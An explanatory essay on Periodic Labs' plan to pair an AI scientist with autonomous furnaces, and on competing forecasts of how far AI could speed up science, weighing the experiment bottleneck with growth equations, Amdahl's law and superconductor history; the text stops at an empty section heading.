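# Periodic Labs and forecasts of AI-driven scientific acceleration

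## Periodic Labs and its case that AI needs laboratories

Periodic Labs is a company in Menlo Park, California, that builds AI systems for scientific research and the laboratories where those systems can test their ideas. Its premise bears on the wider question of how much faster science would go if AI could do the thinking in research.

Research combines cognitive labour, such as reading, theorising, planning and analysis, with physical work on samples and instruments. If a chemist plans for a week and then spends a month at the furnace, software that takes over the planning saves a week. It saves more if it plans well enough to make half the furnace runs unnecessary. Forecasters disagree about how many experiments better planning can eliminate. Some expect AI to deliver a century of technological progress in a decade. Others expect an experiment bottleneck, in which the time, equipment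 and labour needed for physical tests limit progress however much thinking is available.

The answer matters for forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it and begins to transform the economy. Some of those forecasts include explosive growth, meaning economic growth many times faster than today's. A common threshold is 30% a year, at which an economy doubles in under three years. Growth that fast would probably require a great deal of new technology, which people or machines would have to make and test.

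Periodic wants to build an AI scientist, a system meant to propose hypotheses, choose tests and interpret results with little human direction. It is pairing that system with an autonomous laboratory, where robots run experiments and software chooses some or all of them. The two are supposed to form a closed loop, in which each result helps determine the next experiment.

### The company and its money

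Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk founded Periodic in 2025. Fedus trained as a physicist, worked at Google Brain and then moved to OpenAI, where he helped create ChatGPT and later ran post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Cubuk led the work at Google DeepMind on GNoME, a system that predicted new crystals by computation but did not make them. He told Physics Today in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026) that he had expected to stay in academia but saw how much time professors spent writing grant proposals.

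The founders raised a $300 million seed round in September 2025 at a valuation of $1.3 billion, according to *Periodic Labs*, Maini's (2026) profile for the venture firm Contrary. Fedus's announcement of his departure had suggested that OpenAI would invest, but it never did, as TechCrunch reported in *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*.

Periodic very probably closed a much larger round in 2026. In March, it was reportedly in talks to raise $500 million at a $7 billion valuation. By May, the figures were at least $500 million at $7.5 billion, with the investment vehicle AMP in the lead, according to gentic.news' *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation, Raises $500M for AI Science*, an AI-written summary of a Forbes report. Maini still had no confirmation as of June. But Forge Global's *Periodic Labs IPO*, a page from a marketplace for shares in private companies,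 lists a $750 million Series A dated 3 June 2026 at a $7.5 billion valuation, with AMP as the key investor. The page gives 18,024,910 shares at $41.61 each, which comes to $750 million. Periodic does not seem to have announced the deal.

The higher price is weak evidence about the science. AMP belongs to Anjney Midha, who wrote Andreessen Horowitz's case for backing the seed round when he was a partner there. The lead investor in the next round therefore already believed in the company, although one of Forbes's sources described that round as heavily oversubscribed. Maini attributes the increase to early commercial traction rather than to a demonstrated breakthrough.

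Periodic hopes to make a breakthrough in superconductors. These materials carry electric current without resistance, but only below a critical temperature, which is inconveniently low for every known material at ordinary pressure. The best result the founders cite is about 135 kelvin (−138 °C). They are aiming above 200 kelvin (−73 °C), according to TBPN Digest's *Periodic Labs emerges from stealth to build AI scientists for materials discovery* (2025). Physicists have been working on this for decades, and some claims have been retracted. The founders defend this distant target by saying that it breaks down into smaller ones (autonomous synthesis, autonomous measurement, and simulations that a model runs by itself), which would be worth having even if they never find the superconductor.

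By March 2026 Periodic reportedly had revenue and its first customers in the semiconductor industry, and it says it is also targeting space and defence firms. It offers them a model that speeds up the reading, simulations and manual experiments their researchers already do. Many such firms have years of experimental data but little idea how to use it with current AI, so Periodic can train on a customer's data as well as its own. It has not published its prices.

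### How the loop works

The loop begins when a language model reads the literature on a class of compounds and proposes candidates. Quantum-mechanical simulations then narrow the list, for example by estimating whether a given arrangement of atoms would be stable. Fedus described the language model on the podcast No Priors as an orchestration layer that works alongside specialised neural networks.

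Periodic's first laboratory relies on powder synthesis, which involves mixing powders of existing materials in chosen ratios and heating them in a furnace until they react to form a new material. Chemists make a large share of solid materials this way, including superconductors and magnets. The method also suits robots, as Berkeley Lab's A-Lab had already found, because the movements are simple. Cubuk compares the dexterity required to that of the coffee-making robots in airports.

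Instruments then measure what came out of the furnace. When the measurement contradicts the simulation, Periodic treats the measurement as correct and adjusts the model.

That adjustment is the last step, and it borrows directly from Fedus's work on ChatGPT. To train ChatGPT, OpenAI had people choose between pairs of answers, built a reward model that predicted their choices, and then used reinforcement learning (RL, or training by trial and reward) to push the chatbot towards answers that scored well. Periodic wants to use the same method but replace human preferences with the results of experiments. The founders say "nature is our RL environment." The company also plans mid-training, which continues a model's general training on new material before the final tuning. Periodic would use its own simulations, crystal structures and records of how each sample was made.

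One difficulty with this plan is that reinforcement learning normally takes a very large number of attempts, and a furnace run takes hours, whereas a computer can run a programming test in a fraction of a second. Periodic can complete more experiments in a given time (throughput) by buying more furnaces and running them side by side, but that doesn't shorten the time from choosing one experiment to having a result that can guide the next (cycle time). Simulations can provide quick feedback in between, but only as far as they are accurate, and Periodic's founders started the company because they think simulations are not accurate enough.

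### Why the founders think the data must come from a laboratory

Fedus explained the reasoning in October 2026 in an interview on the podcast The Frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the interview in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). The host, Brendan Foody, asked him why language models had broken through first in conversation and programming, and what was still missing for a similar breakthrough in the physical world.

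Chatbots were trained with reward models that learn from human answers to "do you prefer answer A or answer B". Fedus said such a model mostly picks up style, intent and form, and is not very sensitive to whether the answer is correct. This was good enough for a chatbot, but programming needed a stricter training signal. Tests provided it, since programs can be run against them and the internet already held an enormous amount of code with tests attached.

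Mathematics has the same advantage. Days before the interview appeared, OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, some of them with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No program can check in the same way whether an alloy will crack when heated. Fedus argued that a superintelligent system could read everything humans have written, discard claims that contradict one another, run simulations and arrive at several hypotheses about the world, but that it could get no further without a way to test them.

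The founders also make an argument about training data, and Fedus used AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as his example. AlphaFold worked because biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures it could be trained on. Materials science has no equivalent collection, and the data it does have are poor. Two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions. A paper may report a synthesis but leave out most of the choices that made it work. Even basic quantities are unreliable. Published values of formation enthalpy, the energy involved in assembling atoms into a given structure, are so noisy that a model trained on them cannot usefully predict the next compound. The worst problem is that hardly anyone publishes failures. Nearly every synthesis in the literature succeeds, so a model trained on it has little chance of learning the boundary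 between success and failure.

The point about failures seems right, and some independent evidence supports it. For *Material Discovery Bench*, the startup Discovered Materials had seven leading AI models search for new materials that insulate electrically but conduct heat well, which chipmakers would need to stack memory on top of processors. All seven found candidates that passed the computational checks, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run. Across all seven, only one material had a plausible synthesis route. Discovered Materials has its own laboratory, so it stands to gain from this sort of finding, and newer models may do better. Still, knowing how to make a material is evidently a different skill from knowing that it could exist, and it is harder to learn from the literature.

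Periodic's founders justify owning a laboratory, rather than buying data from universities or paying a contractor to run the furnaces, by arguing that a result is of little use without its context. Fedus gave the example of a twenty-year-old set of physics simulations, which is nearly worthless on its own because nobody can tell what the researchers were after or whether they considered the outcome a success. Periodic therefore tries to record the hypothesis and how the experiment went along with the result. At first it had its scientists wear GoPro cameras around the laboratory, but they did not much like this, and the company settled for voice notes and uploaded notebooks. The need for context is a decent reason to control how the data are recorded but a weaker reason to own the laboratory, since a contractor could be paid to keep the same records.

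The larger gap in the argument concerns speed. Even if only an experiment can settle whether a material works, an AI scientist might not need as many experiments as people do now. The experiment bottleneck would loosen a great deal if a model trained on good laboratory data could find in fifty attempts what used to take five thousand, but not if it only halved the number.

Fedus also reported that soon after Periodic set up its laboratory, while it was still small, the scientists and engineers told him they could not make sense of all the data it produced and needed help. For a time at least, interpretation was the bottleneck rather than experiments. This is one anecdote from a man who sells AI for interpreting data, and a backlog can easily form in a new laboratory with few staff. But it is plausible, because automation speeds up the mixing and heating, and data will pile up unless analysis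 speeds up too. AI ought to be good at clearing that backlog, after which the furnaces may well become the constraint again.

### Periodic Neon

The company's first model, Periodic Neon, is aimed at this problem. Released in mid-September 2026, it interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which are one of the main ways to find out what a furnace has produced.

When a beam of X-rays hits a crystal, the regular layers of atoms scatter it in particular directions. A detector records the angles and intensities, which appear on a chart as a row of peaks. Different crystal structures give different peaks, so a chemist can usually identify a powder by comparing its pattern with a library of known ones. ICDD's library, the Powder Diffraction File, held 1,126,213 data sets in its 2026 release.

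Making thousands of samples in an automated laboratory achieves little if they can't be identified, and identification is difficult because a real sample is seldom one pure substance. It may contain leftover ingredients and unwanted by-products whose peaks overlap with those of the target, and grains that lie in the same direction distort the intensities. A new material has no matching entry in the library. Machine learning should help, but experimental patterns with reliable labels are scarce, so researchers have mostly trained their models on simulated patterns, and these models tend to do worse on real ones.

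Neon has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and Periodic post-trained it on data from its own laboratory. Periodic says that Neon outperformed GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark the company built itself. 机器之心 reported the claim without any scores and noted that only Periodic has vouched for it so far. Astra was a demanding comparison because OpenAI had launched the general-purpose model only about two weeks before, after its largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On a diffraction benchmark from May 2026, the best general model matched the full answer only 37.6% of the time, though that figure is probably out of date because newer models, including Astra, have since been released.

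The win that Periodic reports is consistent with the founders' argument that a specialised model with data nobody else has should beat a general one trained on the whole internet. If the test patterns came from the same instruments and the same kinds of powder as the training data, however, Neon had an advantage and might do less well on patterns from a customer's laboratory. Maini counts uncertain generalisability among the main risks to Periodic's business, which depends on a model trained on the company's own problems being useful to firms with different ones.

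Reading diffraction patterns is also only one step of the loop, and there is little public information about the rest. Periodic has announced no new superconductor, and no other new material appears to have come out of its laboratory. It also does not seem to have published its throughput or cycle time; the Forbes report mentioned "thousands of experiments", but not how long they took or how many worked. This does not prove that the work has failed, since the founders said at the launch that they would publish selectively, and a firm with semiconductor customers has good reasons to keep a useful material to itself.

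Human involvement is the hardest part to judge from outside. Periodic describes laboratories that run experiments from end to end, but the story about the GoPros describes scientists doing work worth recording on the laboratory floor. The company has not disclosed how often a person steps in to choose an experiment, fix a failed run or overrule the model's interpretation of a result.

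## The case for a century of progress in a decade

Slow experiments would matter less if AI could replace some of them with reasoning, or make enough progress in fields that need few experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this would be enough for a century of progress in a decade. The decade they describe starts soon after human-AI parity, when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers combined. In March 2025 they thought parity was likely within twenty years and possible much sooner.

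Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated that the AI equivalent was growing 25-fold a year, because a model of given ability was getting ten times cheaper to run each year and companies had two and a half times as much computing power to run it on. The faster growth makes little difference while AI does little research. Once AI effort matches human effort, total effort grows at roughly the AI rate.

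### How much research effort a century takes

MacAskill and Moorhouse convert effort into progress with an equation from growth economics:

*g* = α × *S*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *g* is the yearly rate at which technology improves, *S* is total research effort, *A* is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. They measure technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment.

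The exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns. λ covers "stepping on toes", which happens when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so a hundred times the effort in a year gives about thirty times the progress. β covers "fishing out", which happens because researchers find the easy ideas early and later ones take more work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while progress continued at roughly the same pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse take β = 2.4 from that work. With these values, 4% annual growth in research effort yields 1.25% annual growth in productivity, which they treat as the normal pace.

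Making progress ten times as fast requires an immediate 21.5-fold increase in research effort. Effort must then grow by 40% a year rather than 4%, because researchers are using up the easy ideas ten times as quickly. After ten years, it is about 620 times its original level. An overnight jump is unrealistic, and MacAskill and Moorhouse later round the requirement up to 1,000 times. That still looks low, since the equation gives about 2,700 if effort rises smoothly. However, the difference hardly matters given how much growth they expect.

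They sketch two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not improve its own software in a self-reinforcing loop. In the aggressive one, training runs can still grow and that loop does occur.

| Growth over the decade | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 1,000 times |
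| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| AI research effort | about 10 million times | about 100 trillion times |

The conservative total works out at fivefold growth a year. Elsewhere in the text MacAskill and Moorhouse call it "ten billion-fold", but this must be a slip, because the rows of their own table multiply to 10 million. The slip makes their margin of safety look a thousand times larger than it is. It does not affect their main result, which they worked out from the fivefold annual growth: more than 300 years of progress in ten. (The equation actually gives about 280.)

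A more serious worry is that this extrapolates far beyond the data. Bloom's team studied a period in which research effort grew about twentyfold, and nobody knows whether the same exponents would hold for a ten-million-fold increase.

### What happens when research needs a laboratory

The equation also treats all research as thinking, so it leaves out the experiment bottleneck. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the bottleneck is real but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

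Part of their answer is that slow fields do not hold back all the others. Even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of advances. Mathematics may already be heading that way, judging by OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. But it is odd to count advances like this when the equation measures technology by productivity. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a note that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive, as farming did. If AI makes theorems almost free, they will be a tiny part of the economy, and people will still be waiting for medicines and materials.

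They also expect AI to get more out of existing data and to replace some experiments with simulations, which they say could often be done in materials science. Periodic's founders think current simulations and data are not good enough. Both views could be right, since a huge AI research effort might produce much better simulations, but somebody would probably have to run many experiments to find out where the current ones go wrong.

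MacAskill and Moorhouse's best answer, at least for a laboratory like Periodic's, is that abundant AI research would improve the experiments that still had to be run. If furnace time were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most useful runs and analysing the results. Companies would also have strong reasons to run more experiments, at first with people following an AI's instructions and later with robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not provide the most useful figure, an estimate of how many experiments better planning would save.

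Instead they make a general allowance, supposing that physical limits raise the required growth in cognitive labour tenfold, from 1,000 times to 10,000. The main text simply assumes this number, but a note gives it some support. The note splits research effort into cognitive labour (*C*) and physical labour and equipment (*P*), and combines them as *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3. If *P* does not grow, the initial jump in cognitive labour has to be 3.73 times larger and its growth afterwards 43% faster. Over ten years that comes to about twelve times as much cognitive labour, so tenfold is reasonable if the formula is right.

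The 0.7 is the share of American research spending that goes on labour. That includes technicians' wages and the hours scientists spend at the bench, so the share for thinking alone could well be lower. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI might also take over some of what now counts as non-labour costs. If the value falls below about 0.5 with *P* fixed, their conservative scenario no longer produces a century of progress in a decade.

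The form of the equation matters even more. When *C* and *P* multiply in this way, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of lab equipment, and progress has no ceiling. In another note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less optimistic version, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In this version, AI researchers first do the work that they can split up, and are increasingly left waiting for experiments that must run one after another. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort raises productivity growth to 19.6% a year, above the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up, but this calculation leaves out fishing out altogether. They concede that on this version the case "no longer seems clear". The forecast therefore depends on whether thinking can keep replacing experiments as the amount of thinking grows enormously.

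### Thinking instead of testing

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, argue that better thinking can largely make up for slow experiments. They agree that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would still have to do some waiting. But a good enough thinker could find the answer in old observations, or devise a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could also run many tests at once and untangle the messy results afterwards, which makes sense when thinking takes much less time than experiments.

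Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse and found that the sun's gravity bent their light as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers did not need to wait for this evidence. Before Einstein developed his theory, astronomers had already recorded a slight shift in Mercury's orbit that his theory explained and Newton's did not.

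Einstein's example shows that a brilliant theorist can sometimes learn a great deal from old data. But he had precise measurements of Mercury and a problem that a few equations could settle. A chemist looking for a superconductor has only the patchy published record that Periodic's founders complain about, and reasoning can't recover details that nobody recorded, such as a furnace temperature.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

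Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a narrower forecast and says more about what could slow progress. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He counts those five to ten years from the point when companies can run millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can direct laboratory work as well as analyse data.

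Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks talent limits how often they happen, because the same few people tend to make them and they often come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. That delay is decent evidence that talent was scarce, but it relies on hindsight, because nobody keeps a list of the ideas that looked just as promising in the 1980s and would have failed in the laboratory.

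He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and he puts hardware and materials science in the same category. Many experiments also have to wait for earlier results.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system.
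- **Human constraints**, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.**

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles in time, for instance by replacing animal tests with tests on cells. He also thinks clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect any benefit. He thinks a very effective drug could get through trials in about a year. But experiments still need some minimum number of rounds, so he is "very skeptical" of a hundred years of progress in one year. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten if enough work can be done in parallel.

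Two years later, he still holds this view. In a video promoting Anthropic's stock market listing to investors in November 2026, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness could be things of the past in under ten years, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026). That would be by 2036, the far end of the range in his essay. He was more careful after the shares began trading. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* quotes him as saying that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and trials will still take time.

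### Why many forecasts start with software

In many forecasts of a fast takeoff, AI enters laboratories like Periodic's fairly late. In the sequence MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, AI companies automate their own research early because it needs code and computing power but no wet laboratory. Better AI then finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that this loop would speed up rather than fizzle out as each generation found smaller improvements. The extra cognitive labour then goes into the rest of science, including robotics. People build the first capable robots to AI designs, the robots build factories and more robots, and industrial output might eventually double every few years or even months.

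If this is right, the first stage could happen without Periodic, because AI developers could automate their own research. Periodic's work would matter more in the later stages, which require new materials for robots, chips and power plants, though by then a much more capable general model might have overtaken Periodic's model.

However, AI research is also limited by experiments, because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and the chips for this are scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses such experiments. Each model was given eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data, with 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip for each attempt. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task,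 and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. A run cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for an expert. Efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, and at that rate it would pass ten times the expert level in a little over six months. That projection is doubtful because the trend covers less than a year, and especially because the models' final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

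Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the result of an experiment before anyone ran it, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random variation. That could already make some experiments unnecessary, though not most.

Success at choosing computing experiments may not carry over to experiments with furnaces. The TasteVal tasks have a clear score with little noise, which usually takes under ten minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two older Claude models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Results from a furnace come more slowly and are harder to interpret. If the target compound is missing, it may be unstable, the temperature may have been wrong, or the powder may have been damp.

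Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Skipping this check often does little harm when experiments run on a computer and the scoring has little noise, but a chemist who trusts a single lucky firing could spend weeks trying to improve a material that never existed.

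## The case that physical work will set the pace

Someone who expects AI to produce good ideas easily can doubt that it will bring a century of scientific progress in a decade, because laboratory work, manufacturing and safety tests would still take time.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, develops this argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he considers what happens if machines can perform every task that a person can. He thinks growth could well accelerate, but that "weak links" will delay most of the gain. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI models now choose hypotheses too, so a furnace that takes twelve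 hours is a better example of a weak link.

### Why extra thinking brings shrinking gains

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and more of one is worth little without more of the other. A standard formula for research output, *Y*, with equal weights on cognitive labour (*C*) and physical work (*P*), is:

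*Y* = (½ × *C*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × *P*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If *C*, *P* and *Y* are each set to 1 today and σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to *Y* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*P*). As *C* grows without limit, 0.5/*C* approaches 0 and *Y* approaches 2, so unlimited thinking only doubles output if experimental capacity stays fixed.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for the two inputs, σ equals 1. The table shows how much that choice affects research output, given as a multiple of today's, with *P* fixed.

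| Cognitive labour | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.55 | 3.16 |
| 100 times | 1.35 | 1.98 | 4.46 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | unlimited |

σ barely matters if cognitive labour doubles, but it matters more than anything else if cognitive labour increases a hundredfold. This is a problem for both sides, because laboratories have plenty of experience with modest increases in brainpower but none with enormous ones.

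Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use σ = 0.3 for the tasks that make up the whole economy. They take this value from a survey of earlier estimates of how well machines and workers replace each other, and cite two recent papers with values between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model, such estimates can overstate σ but not understate it. They also point out that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% now, although chips have improved enormously. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

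That is decent evidence about the economy but much weaker evidence about laboratories, where a good simulation might replace a furnace run more easily than a computer replaces a nurse.

### From weak links to growth forecasts

Jones and Tonetti use the same reasoning to estimate what AI could do for GDP. The cognitive half of the work that people now do accounts for about a third of GDP. If AI did that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only about 19%, with σ at 0.3. Even infinite productivity at 95% of all tasks would raise output only 3.6-fold. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, gives the 19% figure for automating half of all inputs. That looks like a slip, since the formula would then give 35%.

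They also simulate growth over time. In their model, research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, so weak links slow discovery as well as production. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in this scenario becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which means that growth has exceeded what the model can describe.

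Jones and Tonetti call this explosion "notably slow", but a takeoff before 2060 would be fast by ordinary standards. Much of the disagreement is about dates. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to arrive sooner and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent growth model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

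Some models assume the bottleneck exists. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), for example, assumes that some physical tasks are essential to unlimited growth. Human labour then survives if at least one of those tasks can't be automated even with unlimited computing power. Good enough robots would therefore defeat the argument, at least for tasks that are bottlenecks because people do them. They would not speed up a furnace much, because atoms take time to rearrange. Growth models built around human labour mostly leave out this kind of delay.

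One of Jones and Tonetti's historical results supports the case for companies like Periodic. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. On this view, automating laboratory work is worth more than improving AI that already reasons very well. The estimate is rough because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated and when.

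Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work rather than from research and development. If they are right, the economy could grow rapidly even if slow laboratories hold science back.

### Where a project spends its time

Karthik Duraisamy, a turbulence researcher, makes the argument field by field in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. He divides what holds science back into insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. AI mostly helps with insight and routine labour. He applies Amdahl's law, from computer design. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *S* times faster, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*) times faster. However large *S* becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

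He guesses that *f* is about 90% for pure mathematics, which allows a tenfold speed-up. He guesses 30% for commercial aviation, which allows only a 1.4-fold speed-up, because companies would still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He has no data to support these percentages, but mathematics has moved much faster than aviation since he wrote in November 2025.

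The same formula works for a materials project with more than two stages. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a project spends 30% of its time on thinking, 50% on laboratory tests, and 20% on scale-up and qualification, which means learning to make the material in quantity and proving to customers that it is reliable. If these stages become *a*, *b* and *c* times faster, the overall speed-up is:

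1 ÷ (0.30/*a* + 0.50/*b* + 0.20/*c*)

| What changes | Overall speed-up | A ten-year project takes |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking 100 times faster | 1.4 | 7 years |
| Tests also 10 times faster | about 4 | 2.5 years |
| Scale-up also 5 times faster | about 11 | 11 months |

Making the thinking a million times faster instead of a hundred times faster would save this project about eleven days. If scale-up stays as slow as it is now, the project can't go more than five times faster, however fast the laboratory work becomes.

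### More furnaces or faster rounds

A laboratory can speed up its testing by raising throughput or by cutting cycle time, and the choice matters. Suppose a chemist has to make six choices in order, such as the ingredients, their ratio and the temperature. Each choice has ten options, and the best option depends on the earlier choices. With ten furnaces, the chemist can test all ten options for one choice in a single two-day round, so the search takes twelve days.

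A thousand furnaces would let the chemist test every combination of three choices at once and finish in two rounds, or four days. Finishing in one round would take a million furnaces. More furnaces can therefore reduce the number of rounds, but the number needed goes up tenfold with each additional choice tested in the same round. A few more furnaces hardly help, which fits Amodei's point about a minimum number of rounds.

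AI can shorten each round of experiments, up to a point. If a firing takes twelve hours and the sample then sits for three days before somebody interprets the results, a model like Periodic Neon could cut the cycle from three and a half days to a little over half a day. To go further, Periodic could look for reactions that finish sooner, but faster interpretation can't speed up a given reaction.

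### From discovery to useful wire

Scale-up has been very slow in superconductivity, the field where Periodic hopes to make its breakthrough. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found that an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper superconducts at around 35 kelvin, beating the previous record of 23. Early in 1987 another group reached 93 kelvin with a related compound containing yttrium, which was exciting because liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant, boils at 77. In 1993 a mercury-based copper oxide raised the record at ordinary pressure to about 135 kelvin, where it stayed for the next thirty years.

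Making wire from these materials was much harder than finding them. They are ceramics, so they crack when bent, and a factory can't draw them out like copper. Current also flows poorly from one crystal grain to the next unless the two line up to within a few degrees. The strong magnetic fields inside a magnet or motor reduce the current further.

Manufacturers' first solution was to pack a bismuth-based copper oxide into silver tubes and roll them flat. This worked but used a lot of silver, and the wire worked poorly in magnetic fields unless it was much colder than liquid nitrogen. The better solution is a metal tape coated with layers that keep the grains aligned, and then with a film, about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, of the yttrium compound or a close relative. Researchers had shown how to align the layers by the early 1990s, but companies only began selling long lengths of the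 tape around 2006, twenty years after the discovery at IBM. In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems and MIT used it to build a fusion magnet that reached 20 tesla.

Better thinking might have saved several years at the start, since the basic idea of the tape did not depend on any new instrument. It would probably have saved less later, when companies were learning to lay a nearly flawless film along hundreds of metres of metal at an acceptable price. They had to build the machines, run them and see what went wrong. But part of the delay was commercial, and the tape might have arrived sooner with more buyers. Copper wire is cheap and good, and few customers badly wanted an alternative until fusion companies appeared.

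Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on this human side. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a new technology spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt them around the new machines, which took decades.

### Google DeepMind's own pace

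AI companies are an interesting test of the argument because they can use their own models immediately, without having to persuade customers to adopt them. Training runs are their equivalent of furnace runs.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. By then AI was writing over 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

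Amdahl's law makes this less surprising. If writing code took up a fifth of a research project and AI made it ten times faster, the project would go only 1.2 times faster, which a company might struggle to notice.

By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, said in November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that he also credited it with the quicker pace of releases. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

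The two statements may be compatible. If other sources of progress have weakened, self-improvement could be a major factor in recent gains while total progress stays close to its old rate. A company can also release models more often without doing research faster. The incentives differ too, since rapid acceleration counts as a risk in a safety report, while a chief executive talking to the Financial Times has reasons to advertise it. The October report is the better evidence because it comes from a formal assessment, but it covers the period before most of those releases.

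### Why the shares might change

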